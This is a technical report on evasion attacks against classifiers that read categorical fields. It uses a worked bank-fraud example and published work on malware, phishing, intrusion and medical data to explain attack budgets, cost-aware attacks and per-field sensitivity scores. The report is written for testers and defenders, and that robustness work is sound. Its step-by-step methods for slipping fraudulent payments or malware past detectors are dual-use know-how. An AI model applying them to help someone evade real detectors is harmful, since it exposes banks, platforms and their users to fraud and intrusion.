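# Evasion attacks on classifiers with categorical features: measuring feature sensitivity and finding the most exposed inputs

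## Classifiers that read categories, and what evasion means

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier gives the wrong label. Most research on these attacks has concerned images, where an attacker can change the brightness of every pixel imperceptibly. Many classifiers in daily use instead take records whose entries come from fixed lists, such as device types, diagnosis codes or actions in a system log. An attacker cannot alter such an entry slightly and has to replace it with another from the list, which changes how one measures and searches for attacks.

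A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. Most classifiers compute a score for each possible label and return the label with the highest score. They learn how to compute these scores from training data, which consists of past records whose correct labels are already known. When there are only two labels, one score is enough. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes spam and malware filters this way, with a negative score meaning legitimate and any other score meaning malicious. A categorical feature, or field, is an entry in a record that takes one value from a finite list with no natural order.

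*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses records of this kind from security and medicine. One data set holds 242,467 reports of network attacks from a security vendor. Each report is a sequence of 20 log entries, labeled as a common, intermediate or urgent threat. Each position in the sequence is a field that an attacker could fill with any of 1,103 entries, so there are more than 10^60 possible reports. Another data set covers the medical visits of 7,314 patients. Each visit is a subset of 4,130 diagnosis codes, and the classifier scores how likely the patient is to develop heart failure. A field is the presence or absence of one code at one visit, so a patient with the maximum of 200 visits has 826,000 fields.

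Their malware data describe about 31,000 Windows programs, each labelled benign or malicious, using 5,000 signatures. The signatures are traits that human experts selected, and each is a categorical field with two values, present or absent. Other datasets have many more such fields. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) used a collection of Android apps with 545,333 of them, including the permissions that an app requests. In *DeepTrust* (2025), a defence for Android malware detectors, the same family of features had grown to 1,461,078.

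### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Nobody can follow a decision over a million fields on paper, so an invented classifier will serve for the worked examples. Suppose that a bank screens payments on three fields. Country is home (0 points), near (1) or far (3). Device is known (0) or new (2). Channel is app (0), web (1) or phone (2). The classifier adds up the points and flags the payment at 4 or more. Three countries, two devices and three channels make 18 possible records, and the classifier flags these eight:

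| Country | Device | Channel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| far | new | phone | 7 |
| far | new | web | 6 |
| far | new | app | 5 |
| far | known | phone | 5 |
| near | new | phone | 5 |
| far | known | web | 4 |
| near | new | web | 4 |
| home | new | phone | 4 |

The payment in the third row has a total of 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. If it is fraudulent, the fraudster could change one field by sending the same payment from a device that the bank already knows. The total would drop to 3 and the payment would pass. Changing the channel would not help, since the app already adds no points and the other two channels add some.

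### How categories become numbers

The payment classifier looks up points in a table, but most trained models multiply and add, so they need numbers in place of words. Numbering the categories implies relationships between them that don't exist. For example, Guo and Berkhahn (2016) point out in *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables* that if red, blue and yellow become 1, 2 and 3, the model's input for blue is the average of its inputs for red and yellow.

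One-hot encoding avoids this. It gives each category its own position in a list, puts a 1 at the position of the category that is present and a 0 everywhere else. *Feature embedding in click-through rate prediction* (2022), on models that predict whether a user will click, has a device field with four values, in which a PC becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and a laptop (0, 1, 0, 0). The payment classifier needs 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 positions. With bars between the fields, the record far, new, app becomes

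(0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0),

and the points, in the same order, are (0, 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 0, 1, 2). Multiplying position by position and adding gives 5, as before.

Guo and Berkhahn criticize one-hot encoding because it grows unwieldy when a field has many values and treats every pair of values as equally unrelated. They instead give each category an embedding, a short list of numbers that the model learns in training along with its other parameters. On sales data from a German chain, this represented each of 1,115 shops with 10 numbers instead of 1,115, and shops with a similar effect on the prediction ended up close together. Mathematically, an embedding is one more layer on top of the one-hot list. Multiplying the table of learned numbers by a list with a single 1 in it selects the entry for that category. The model's input is therefore still the one-hot list, and an attacker changes that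 list.

### Why a small step lands on no real category

The standard attacks on image classifiers use gradients. The gradient of a score gives, for each input position, how fast the score rises as the value at that position increases slightly. An attacker repeatedly moves the input a short way against the gradient of the correct label's score. This works well for images. Like a categorical feature, a pixel has a finite set of values, the whole numbers from 0 to 255, but rounding to the nearest one changes the pixel by at most half a grey level.

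In the payment classifier the gradient of the total is just the list of points. Starting from far, new, app, subtract a tenth of that list:

(0, −0.1, 0.7 | 0, 0.8 | 1, −0.1, −0.2).

The total is now 3.1, low enough to pass, but no payment can have these numbers, because its country would be 0.7 far and -0.1 near. The natural fix is to set the largest number in each field to 1 and the others to 0, but this gives back the original payment (far, new, app), which still scores 5 points.

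The step above has a Euclidean (straight-line) length of about 0.44, while exchanging any category for another has length √2, about 1.41. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) describes the problem this causes for records that mix categories with measurements. If a limit on Euclidean distance is tight enough to keep the measurements realistic, it practically rules out changing a category. If it is loose enough to allow such a change, the measurements can become unrealistic.

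The difficulty remains when a classifier uses embeddings. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, encountered it with a film review classifier that turned each word into 128 numbers. Its dictionary had 10,000 words and a stand-in for all others. That leaves 10,001 legitimate points in a space of 128 dimensions, and a small step from one of them almost never ends on another. The attacker therefore cannot follow the gradient in small steps, but the gradient may still help identify promising substitutions. *HotFlip* (2017) used gradients this way on text, and its smallest change was to swap one character for another.

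Results can be far off when an attack ignores these constraints. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested a classifier of network traffic on 1,000 records with two numerical fields and two categorical ones, the protocol and the state of the connection. They used HopSkipJumpAttack, a method from image research that estimates a gradient from the classifier's outputs. The attack changed the label on 81.8% of the records, but in the altered records the one-hot positions for the connection state, which should hold 0 or 1, reached values as high as 247,739. When Silva and colleagues set the largest position in each categorical field to 1 and the rest to 0, the share of records with a changed label fell to 42.9%.

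The lower figure, 42.9%, understates the classifier's exposure. The records were repaired only after the attack had finished, so the figure measures how many invalid results still changed the label after rounding. In the same experiment, A2PM, which uses the categories and ranges in the data to stay among valid records throughout its search, changed the label on 89.2% of the records. It also altered the numerical fields, within limits, so categories alone do not account for that number. A tester who discards impossible records to avoid overstating a classifier's weakness can therefore understate it by not also searching among valid records.

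### Measuring the change and its effect

Because the length of a step means little here, most work on categorical records counts changed fields. The Hamming distance between two records is the number of fields in which they differ. The payments (far, new, app) and (far, known, app) are at distance 1, and no two payments are more than 3 apart because each has three fields. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) associates Hamming distance with attacks that change a few entries by any amount, and Euclidean distance with attacks that change every entry by a tiny amount. Zhang and colleagues note that for a spam filter, the Hamming distance is often the number of words the spammer modified. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack & Adversarial Training* (2022) gives the example of genetic data, in which only a few nucleotides mutate.

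Distances here are counted in fields. Some authors, including Silva and colleagues, count one-hot positions instead, so a single exchange counts as 2, because one position goes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The count also treats all exchanges alike, however difficult they would be for a real attacker, who may be unable to change some fields at all.

The effect of a change needs its own measure. The margin of a record is the score for its correct label minus the highest score for any other label. In symbols, with *y* for the correct label and *s* for the scores,

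margin(*x*) = *s*_y(*x*) − max over *k* ≠ *y* of *s*_k(*x*).

A positive margin means the decision is right, and a negative margin means it is wrong. To give the payment classifier margins, we can set the score for "flag" to the total and the score for "pass" to a constant 3.5, which leaves every decision unchanged. The fraudulent payment (far, new, app) then has a margin of 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, and switching to a known device lowers it to −0.5. The sign convention varies between papers. *AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) subtracts in the opposite order, so the attacker tries to raise the number to zero or above.

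Changing a feature can alter the margin without changing the label. The input (far, new, phone) has 7 points and a margin of 3.5. Changing the device from new to known lowers the score to 5 points and the margin to 1.5, but the classifier still flags the input.

### Evasion, poisoning and the attacker's knowledge

An attacker can also do harm before the classifier exists. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides attacks by the stage at which they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary inserts or modifies training data, or tampers with the model's parameters, so that the trained classifier is faulty. In an evasion attack, the adversary modifies the input to a finished classifier and leaves the classifier itself unchanged. Older work, including that of Zhang and colleagues, also calls poisoning attacks causative and evasion attacks exploratory.

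Suppose the bank derives its points from past payments, and a fraudster gets many frauds from far countries recorded as legitimate. The bank might then give far 1 point instead of 3, so the payment far, new, app would total 3 and pass with no field changed. This is poisoning, whereas evasion leaves the table of points alone and changes the device. Backdoor attacks do both: the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to an input. The rest of this report covers only evasion. Concern about evasion in this setting is older than the fame of image attacks suggests, since NIST traces it through work on spam filters from 2004 back to a 1988 paper.

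An attacker's options depend on what he knows. With white-box access, he has the model's parameters, any gradients available and, in NIST's definition, the training data. With black-box access, he can only submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST separates black-box attacks that receive scores from those that receive only the final label. For the payment far, new, phone, an attacker who sees scores learns that switching to a known device lowers the score by 2 points. If he sees only labels, he gets "flag" both times and learns only that this one change was not enough.

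NIST uses the term gray-box for the wide range of cases between full knowledge of the classifier and none. In the competition behind *DeepTrust*, for instance, the attacker knows the list of features and the rule that turns scores into labels, and may query the detector without limit. Even full knowledge doesn't always give the attacker a gradient. Silva and colleagues experimented on a classifier made of decision trees, which have no gradient, so they had to leave out the one attack in their toolkit that requires one.

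NIST considers black-box attackers more realistic, while testing against white-box attackers shows the worst case. An outside assessor may not have white-box access. In the service that Orsini and colleagues propose, the owner of a classifier keeps the model private, replaces all category values with integers, and answers queries with a label and a confidence. The assessor can then look for records whose label flips without learning what the fields mean.

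## Attackers who may change a limited number of fields

The attacker starts from a record *x* that the classifier labels correctly. He may change at most ε fields, where ε is his budget, and he wants a wrong label. Writing *d* for the Hamming distance, he can reach any record *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε. Bao and colleagues define the attack as a search among these records for the highest score of a wrong label. With *y* for the correct label and *s* for the scores, the attacker's problem is to

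maximise *s*_k(*x′*) over all *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε and all *k* ≠ *y*.

When there are two labels whose scores are probabilities, this is all he needs, because one score can rise only if the other falls. In other classifiers it can lead him astray. The payment classifier always gives "pass" a score of 3.5, so no change of fields can raise it, and yet a fraudster can get a payment through by lowering the score for "flag". Orsini and colleagues avoid the problem by using the difference between the two scores. In terms of the margin, the attacker's problem is then to

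minimise margin(*x′*) over all *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε,

and he succeeds if the result is negative.

The payment (far, new, phone) has 7 points and a margin of 3.5. With a budget of 1, the fraudster does best by changing the country to home, but this leaves 4 points and a margin of 0.5, so the classifier still flags the payment. With a budget of 2, he can also switch to a known device, which leaves 2 points, and the payment passes. The smallest number of permitted changes that flips a decision is the record's minimum adversarial distance, here 2. The other seven payments that the classifier flags all have a distance of 1. The attack success rate, meaning the share of tested records that the attacker flips, is hard to interpret without the budget. If all eight payments are fraudulent, it is 7 out of 8 at a budget of 1 and 8 out of 8 at a budget of 2.

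### Kinds of change and kinds of success

Bao and colleagues distinguish substitutions, insertions and deletions. In a one-hot list, a substitution moves the 1 in a field to another position, as when "far" becomes "home". An insertion turns a 0 into a 1 in an empty field, and a deletion turns a 1 into a 0. Patient histories allow insertions and deletions of diagnosis codes, each of which changes one field. Payments allow only substitutions, because every payment has a country, device and channel.

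When the record is a log, inserting an entry can mean filling an empty position, which changes one field. It can also mean adding an entry between two existing ones, which shifts every later entry by one position, so a single action by the attacker could change most of the fields in the record.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The two are equivalent when there are only two labels. In the network reports with three threat levels, an untargeted attack succeeds if it changes "urgent" to "intermediate", although an intruder would presumably much prefer "common". Orsini and colleagues test only untargeted attacks.

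Silva and colleagues tested Boundary Attack on 1,000 records of network traffic, repairing the categories afterwards. Boundary Attack is an image method that pushes a record towards the point where the label changes. It changed the label on 94 records when any wrong label would do, and on 109 when the aim was to make malicious traffic look benign. Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, and the classifier and records were the same both times, so the untargeted search must have missed flips that existed. A measured success rate therefore depends on the quality of the search as well as on the classifier. A2PM, which stays among valid records throughout, made 84.5% of the 737 malicious records pass as benign.

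### The number of records within the budget

If a record has *n* fields with *m* values each, there are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* fields to change, and each of them can take any of *m* − 1 other values. The number of altered records within the budget is therefore

Σ C(*n*, *k*)(*m* − 1)^*k*, summed over *k* from 1 to ε.

In the payment classifier, the fields differ in how many values they can take, so one has to count the payments at each distance directly. Each payment has 5 others at distance 1, 8 at distance 2 and 4 at distance 3, which makes 17, or 18 with the original.

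Each network report has 20 positions, with 1,103 possible entries for each position. The table shows how many altered versions of one report the attacker can produce, and how long it would take to try them all at a million per second.

| Budget | Altered records | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,040 | 0.02 seconds |
| 2 | 230,758,800 | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10^12 | 18 days |
| 4 | 7.1 × 10^15 | 226 years |
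| 5 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 800,000 years |

Having only two values per field does not protect a classifier if there are many fields. The Windows malware records have 5,000 such fields. Bao and colleagues let the attacker change up to 14 of them, which allows about 7 × 10^40 altered versions of each program's record.

An attacker can't try them all, so what he can see matters. Bao and colleagues measured this on the network reports with a budget of 5. An attack that used only scores needed about 37,000 queries per success and flipped 80% of the reports. Their method, which also uses gradients to pick promising fields, needed 111 queries and flipped 92%. The two attacks use different search algorithms, so the gradients don't explain the whole gap. A version of their method that picks candidate fields at random is a fairer comparison. It needed 2,500 queries and flipped 74%. On the patient records,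 both versions flipped 94%, but the one with gradients needed 20 queries and the other 7,108.

Neither Bao and colleagues nor Orsini and colleagues cover an attacker who sees only labels. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tried HopSkipJumpAttack, which can work from labels alone, in *FraudBench*, a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk classifiers, but ran it on only some cases because it took so much computing. Less access makes a flip harder to find but does not change whether one exists, so a record's minimum adversarial distance is the same for all these attackers.

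### What NP-hardness means for a single record

Bao and colleagues and Orsini and colleagues both call the attacker's search an NP-hard knapsack problem. In a knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the goal is to choose the items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Here the items are field changes, their value is the drop in the margin, and the limit is the budget. If a problem is NP-hard, a method that solved every case of it in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size) could also be used to solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a polynomial-time method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

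This claim is about the worst case, so constructing difficult cases is enough to prove it. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) takes a logic puzzle, a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and builds a classifier with one decision tree for each condition. Finding an input with the desired label then amounts to solving the puzzle, so a fast method for evading every tree classifier would also solve every such puzzle quickly. Practical classifiers such as fraud detectors are not built from logic puzzles, however, and the paper allows that tree classifiers produced by ordinary training may be easy to evade.

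The difficulty also depends on the type of classifier. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that finding the smallest number of changes is NP-hard for neural networks with several layers but takes only polynomial time for perceptrons, which add up points as the payment classifier does. In a sum, the effect of changing one field doesn't depend on the others, so the attacker can work out the largest drop that each field allows and make the changes with the largest drops first. For the payment far, new, phone, the drops are 3, 2 and 2, and he needs a total of at least 4, so he changes two fields. This is a knapsack problem in which all the items weigh the same, so he packs the most valuable ones. The method can fail for a neural network with several layers, where the effect of a new device may depend on the country.

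The hardness also depends on letting the budget grow. If ε is fixed, there are at most (*nm*)^ε altered records, so an attacker can try them all in polynomial time. This helps little at a budget of 5, but at a budget of 1 or 2 exhaustive search is practical, so NP-hardness does not stop the attacker.

A single record's exposure therefore depends on the smallest change that flips its label. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, describe websites by 30 fields with three values each, which allows about 2 × 10^14 different records. They assign a cost to each change and try altered records in order of total cost until one passes as legitimate, which guarantees that they find the lowest-cost evasion. The search took a median of 0.3 seconds per site. It could stop early because half of the sites that could evade detection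 did so at a cost of 2 or less, on a scale where the easiest changes cost 1. The search needs only the classifier's labels.

An attacker also doesn't need the best solution. Any change within the budget that flips the classifier's decision is enough, and he can confirm it with one query. NP-hardness is a bigger problem for a defender who wants to show that no such change exists, because he has to rule out every record within the budget.

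### Changes with different prices

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that it makes more sense to ask what an attack costs than how much it changes the record. Suppose a fraudster replaces an Android phone with an iPhone. It is unclear whether this is a small change or a large one, but it certainly has a price. They give each change a price *c*_i, which can depend on the field, the old value and the new value, and add the prices up:

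*c*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ *c*_i(*x*_i, *x′*_i), summed over the fields *i*.

The limit then applies to the total weight of the attacker's changes instead of the number of fields changed. If every change has weight 1, the total is the Hamming distance again.

When changes have different prices, the attack with the fewest changes may not be the cheapest. Suppose our fraudster pays $10 to route a payment through a near country, $30 to route it through the home country, $50 to use a known device, and $1 to change the channel. The payment far, new, web has 6 points. He can lower its score to 3 with one change, from far to home, for $30. Changing the country to near and the channel to app also lowers it to 3, but costs only $11. A tester who allows one change would find the first attack and miss the one the fraudster would choose. Sorting the changes by how much they lower the score also stops working,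 because a large drop may cost too much for the points it removes. Finding the cheapest attack is then a knapsack problem, even for a classifier that only adds up points.

Kireev and colleagues also consider the attacker's gain. He attacks only if the gain from a successful attack, minus its cost, is at least some minimum profit τ. He will therefore spend up to *g*(*x*) − τ on a record *x*, where *g*(*x*) is the gain, so more valuable records justify more expensive attacks. A fraudster who expects to gain $20 from the payment above would spend $11 on the attack but not $30.

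Requiring the attacker to at least break even can greatly reduce his success. One of Kireev and colleagues' data sets describes about 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of them bots, and the attacker can buy older accounts, likes and retweets. With unlimited money, he flipped 87% of the records that the classifier had got right, averaged over three types of classifier. When he had to at least break even, he flipped 22%. On card payments, where he could change the type of card, the email domain and the type of device, the figure fell only from 68% to 56%. A successful attack there made an average profit of between about $10 and $125, depending on the classifier. These results depend on the accuracy of the estimated prices and gains. A defender has to guess the attacker's costs, but Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound is enough, because a classifier that withstands attackers with low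 costs also withstands those with higher ones.

Allagan and colleagues score each change to a phishing site by how long it takes. A change that a phisher can make within a day, such as tidying up a web address, counts as one unit, and one that takes weeks, such as building up traffic to the site, counts as four. They base this scale on earlier research in which the median phishing campaign lasted less than 21 hours. They allow only changes that make a site look more legitimate. The median evasion required 2 units for all four of their classifiers, from logistic regression to boosted trees, although accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%.

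They conclude that no classifier can raise this cost unless the fields or the prices change. Their proof shows only that if some share of sites can pass with a single change at the lowest price, at least that share has an evasion cost no higher than that price. This follows from the definitions, and the share depends on the classifier. The agreement between four quite different classifiers is better evidence, but it comes from one data set and one list of prices.

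Drawing up that list usually takes an expert who knows every field. *T-LARA* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, proposes using a language model to estimate how hard each field is to change, by reasoning about the field and looking up information on the web. An agent called the Generator then uses these estimates to construct altered records that respect the rules of the domain, and a Critic agent gives it feedback over several rounds. Because the method needs no gradients, it works with any type of classifier. It could bring this kind of testing to organisations that have no such expert, but the language model's mistakes would carry over into the assessment. Overestimating the difficulty is the more serious mistake, because it leads the defender to dismiss an easy attack, while underestimating it leads only to worry about an impractical one.

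### Impossible changes and impossible records

Attackers can't change some fields at all. In financial data, Zeng and colleagues note, a fraudster may influence the details of a transaction or what he reports about himself, but he can't freely edit credit-bureau records, account history or the platform's internal risk scores. Other fields depend on each other. The monthly instalment on a loan follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term, so an applicant who chooses a different term also changes the instalment, and this single decision produces a Hamming distance of 2.

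A tester can build such rules into the search. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) represents records as nodes in a graph and connects two of them only if the attacker could turn one into the other. The length of each edge is the cost of that change, so the cheapest attack is the shortest path to a record with a different label.

The alternative is to ignore the rules during the search and throw out invalid records afterwards. Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches on loan applications, using the same neural network and the same limit on the size of the changes. Throwing out invalid records left 3.7 usable flips on average, while enforcing the rules and protecting the unalterable fields during the search produced 2,832.3. The limit allowed each input to move by only 0.1, far too little to turn a 0 into a 1 in a one-hot list, so these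 flips came from numerical fields. The figures are therefore weak evidence about categorical records, but the same mechanism made Silva and colleagues' rounded results too low.

In work on card payments, Zeng and colleagues separated the rules for valid records from the limits on the attacker, two constraints that differ because a valid record may still be one that no fraudster could produce. Enforcing valid categories during the search increased the number of usable flips, but protecting the fields that the attacker can't alter then suppressed them.

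The experiment by Silva and colleagues shows how much a test can mislead when it allows invalid records. After they ran HopSkipJumpAttack in its original form for images, every one-hot position for the connection state averaged over 700, although the averages should sum to 1. Their testing tool, AURORA, therefore gives less weight to altered records that lie too far from the originals. The typical distance here was 147, against a threshold of about 4, so each changed label counted as little more than a thousandth of one. This weighting reduced the share of changed labels from 81.8% to 0.12%. The attacks that produced valid records kept their full weight.

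AURORA then combines its measurements into a robustness score from 0 to 100, which the discount can make misleadingly high. The same classifier scored 13, or "not robust", against the strongest of the attacks suited to tables, and 73, or "robust", against the strongest of the unmodified image attacks. The second score was higher because the tool had discounted nearly all of the image attacks' successes. It is reasonable to disregard impossible records, but they should not count as evidence that a classifier is robust. Silva and colleagues present the 73 as a warning of how a user could misjudge a model.

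Even A2PM's 89.2% does not measure what an intruder could achieve. The threshold of 4 lets an attack change both categorical fields without any discount, and the test does not check whether an intrusion would still work over a different protocol.

When nobody has written the rules down, a tester can try to infer them from the data. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses an attack called CaFA, which searches the data for combinations of values that seem to be forbidden. It then alters a record, checks it against these rules with a SAT solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together) and repairs it if necessary. However, a combination may be missing from the data simply because it is rare. For example, if no customer has yet paid by phone from a distant country with a known device, a fraudster could still do so, and a tester relying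 on rules inferred from past payments would miss the attack.

### Testing without rules

Many tests use no such rules. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of attacks on network intrusion data, lets the attacker alter every field it retains and lists this among its limitations. Orsini and colleagues omit the rules deliberately. They argue that attack techniques and computer systems vary so much that writing rules for each case takes a lot of work, and that nobody can write rules for an attack that has not been seen before. A company that knows which fields an attacker can alter can supply the list to their tool, AdvCat.

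Rules about which records are realistic only remove records from the set that the attacker can reach. If no record within the budget flips the decision, then no realistic one does either, whatever the rules turn out to be. Showing that no record flips it requires a proof or an exhaustive search, because a partial search may miss a flip.

If a search has no rules about which changes are allowed, the flip it finds may rely on a change that nobody can make. Orsini and colleagues tested DeepLog, an intrusion detector that predicts the next entry in a log and raises an alarm when the actual entry is different. DeepLog read windows of 10 entries, and they allowed up to 5 modifications. They reported a complete loss of accuracy in predicting entries. In practice, an intruder might have to replace half of what the detector reads with entries chosen by the search. Orsini and colleagues point out that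 intruders can alter or remove logs, which is true of some intruders. For an intruder with less control, the test overstates the share of records he could flip and understates how hard it would be to flip the rest.

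## Scoring how sensitive a classifier is to each field

To harden a classifier, a defender needs to know which fields an attacker would gain most by changing. A field's sensitivity is how much the classifier's output changes when the field changes. This definition leaves several choices open, and different reasonable choices can rank the same fields differently.

### Changing one field at a time

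One-at-a-time sensitivity comes from changing a single field while all the others stay as they are. Write *x*[*i*→*v*] for the record *x* with field *i* set to the value *v*. The effect on the margin is

drop(*i*, *v*) = margin(*x*) − margin(*x*[*i*→*v*]),

and a positive drop moves the record towards a wrong label.

A tester first queries the classifier on the original record, then on every version of the record that changes one field to an alternative value and leaves the other fields as they were. For *n* fields with *m* values each, this takes *n*(*m* − 1) queries after the first. A payment takes 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 such queries, because the country has two alternatives, the device has one and the channel has two.

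Testing a network report takes 20 × 1,102 = 22,040 queries, one for each altered report within a budget of 1. A tester who runs them all knows for certain whether any single change flips the report's classification. Bao and colleagues consider this too many queries for the first step of an attack. The number is more manageable for a defender, who can test a sample of reports. A sample of 1,000 takes about 22 million queries, or 22 seconds at a million queries per second.

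### The average replacement and the attacker's choice

The procedure gives one drop for each alternative value. To get a single number per field, a tester can average the drops or take the one that helps the attacker most. The table shows, for each flagged payment, how many replacements of each field make it pass.

| Flagged payment | Total | Country | Device | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| far, new, phone | 7 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
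| far, new, web | 6 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| far, new, app | 5 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| far, known, phone | 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| near, new, phone | 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| far, known, web | 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| near, new, web | 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| home, new, phone | 4 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| **Share flipped by the best replacement** | | 5/8 | 4/8 | 5/8 |
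| **Average over replacements** | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 |

When fields are scored by their best replacement, the channel ties with the country and the device comes last. Using the average instead swaps the channel and the device. A bank that relied on the average might spend money on recognising devices and neglect the channel, even though a fraudster can flip more payments by changing the channel than by changing the device.

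The average is lower for the channel because it includes replacements that no fraudster would choose. The payment (near, new, web) passes if a fraudster moves it to the app but stays flagged if he moves it to the phone, so the channel's average for this payment is only half a flip. The device has only one alternative value, so averaging does not lower its score.

The more values a field has, the more the average over replacements can understate the effect of the best one. Suppose that one of the 1,103 log entries, placed in a certain position, makes every network report look harmless, and that the other entries have no effect. The average for that position is about 1/1,102, or 0.0009. A yes-or-no field that flips only 1% of reports would have an average 11 times as high.

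Averages describe the effect of accidental errors, such as a clerk's wrong entry, better than the worst case does. They also indicate how long an attacker would have to guess. If he sees only labels and tries entries at random, he needs about 550 attempts on average to find the one that works. A score based on the best replacement may depend on one value that no real attacker could produce, so a tester should apply any rules about which changes are possible before taking the maximum.

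### Scores, labels and the choice of records

The table counts changed labels. A tester who can see scores may prefer to find the most that changing each field can lower a payment's total, then average these drops over all the payments. The drop counts as zero if every replacement would raise the total. Over the eight payments, the average is 2.125 points for the country, 1.5 for the device and 1.375 for the channel. Like the table, this measure uses the best replacement, but it puts the device ahead of the channel.

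Whether a change stops a payment from being flagged depends on the payment's starting total as well as the number of points removed. Switching to a known device removes two points from (far, new, phone) and (far, new, web), but both stay flagged. Moving a payment from the web to the app removes only one point, but that is enough to stop the two web payments with a total of 4 from being flagged.

If no single change can get a payment passed, labels give no information about which field matters most. Every field of (far, new, phone) has a label-based sensitivity of zero, and only the scores show that changing the country brings the payment closest to passing. The choice of score also matters. Bao and colleagues define sensitivity as the rise in the score of a wrong label, which would be zero for every field of the payment classifier, so the drop in the margin is a safer measure.

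Sensitivities also differ between records. Changing the device never helps an attacker with (far, known, phone), but it flips the classifier's decision on (home, new, phone). An attacker trying to get one payment through needs the scores for that payment, while a defender deciding which field to verify more carefully needs an average over many payments.

That average can mislead if it includes records that nobody wants to flip. Suppose that the bank's data contain the eight flagged payments and 992 legitimate ones. The legitimate payments were all made by phone from home on a known device, and each scores 2 points. If the tester counts every change of label, the best replacement of the country flips 997 of the 1,000 payments, while the best replacement of the device flips 996 and that of the channel flips only 5. Nearly all these flips turn a legitimate payment into a flagged one. Among the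 eight flagged payments, which are the ones a fraudster cares about, the country and the channel flip 5 each.

Published figures are hard to interpret when a paper omits these choices. Bao and colleagues averaged their measure over all records in a data set, but their formula does not specify the replacement value. On the patient records, one feature had an average of 0.24 and most others were below 0.04. On the network reports, one feature exceeded 0.5 and the rest stayed under 0.2. They conclude that changing this one feature is enough for a successful attack. The average alone does not show this, because it would also be 0.5 if the change moved the score by 1 on half of the reports and had no effect on the rest.

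Each field in the malware records has only two values, so there is only one possible replacement. The averages for all 5,000 signatures lay between 0.435 and 0.502, which Bao and colleagues take to mean that the signatures contribute about equally. If changing any one signature raised the wrong label's score by more than 0.4 on average, one or two changes should flip most programs, yet their attack flipped only 75% with up to 10 changes. The reported averages may therefore be on a different scale from the formula.

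### Influence in the theory of Boolean functions

Mathematicians have studied the same quantity for functions whose inputs and output each take two values, called Boolean functions. *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function* (2021) gives the usual definition. The influence of variable *i* is the probability that flipping it changes the output, when every combination of inputs is equally likely:

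inf(*i*) = Pr[*f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x* with variable *i* flipped)].

A yes-or-no field has only one alternative value, so averaging over replacements and choosing the best one give the same result. The definition of influence settles the other choices by counting label changes in both directions over all possible records. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) calls a variable "pivotal" for a given input if flipping it changes the output, so its influence is the share of inputs at which it is pivotal. For numerical outputs such as scores, *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* defines influence as the expected absolute change, and credits the idea to Ben-Or and Linial.

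The total influence is the sum of the influences of all the variables. As *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) explains, this equals the average sensitivity, which is the average number of single-variable flips that change the output at a random input. If a classifier has a total influence of 3, an input has on average three fields that would each flip the decision if changed alone.

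Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved that if a Boolean function is balanced, meaning it outputs 1 on exactly half of its inputs, some variable has an influence of at least *c* log *n*/*n*, where *c* is a constant. The same line of work shows that a group of roughly *n*/log *n* variables can almost always determine the output, whatever values the others take. Relying a little on every field therefore cannot completely protect a balanced classifier from evasion.

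These guarantees are too weak to describe practical attacks. For 5,000 fields, *n*/log *n* is about 590, which the guarantees multiply by another constant, whereas the malware attacks changed at most 14 fields. The theorem also treats all combinations of fields as equally likely, but real programs make up a tiny fraction of those combinations.

A field with more than two values can be "flipped" in more than one way. *Enhanced noise sensitivity, 2D directed polymers and Stochastic Heat Flow* (2025), a paper in probability theory, defines influence by redrawing the variable at random. For an output of 0 or 1, the influence is the probability that the output changes after the redraw. Because the redraw can return the old value, this probability is lower than the average over replacements with a different value. With *m* equally likely values, it is (*m* − 1)/*m* times that average.

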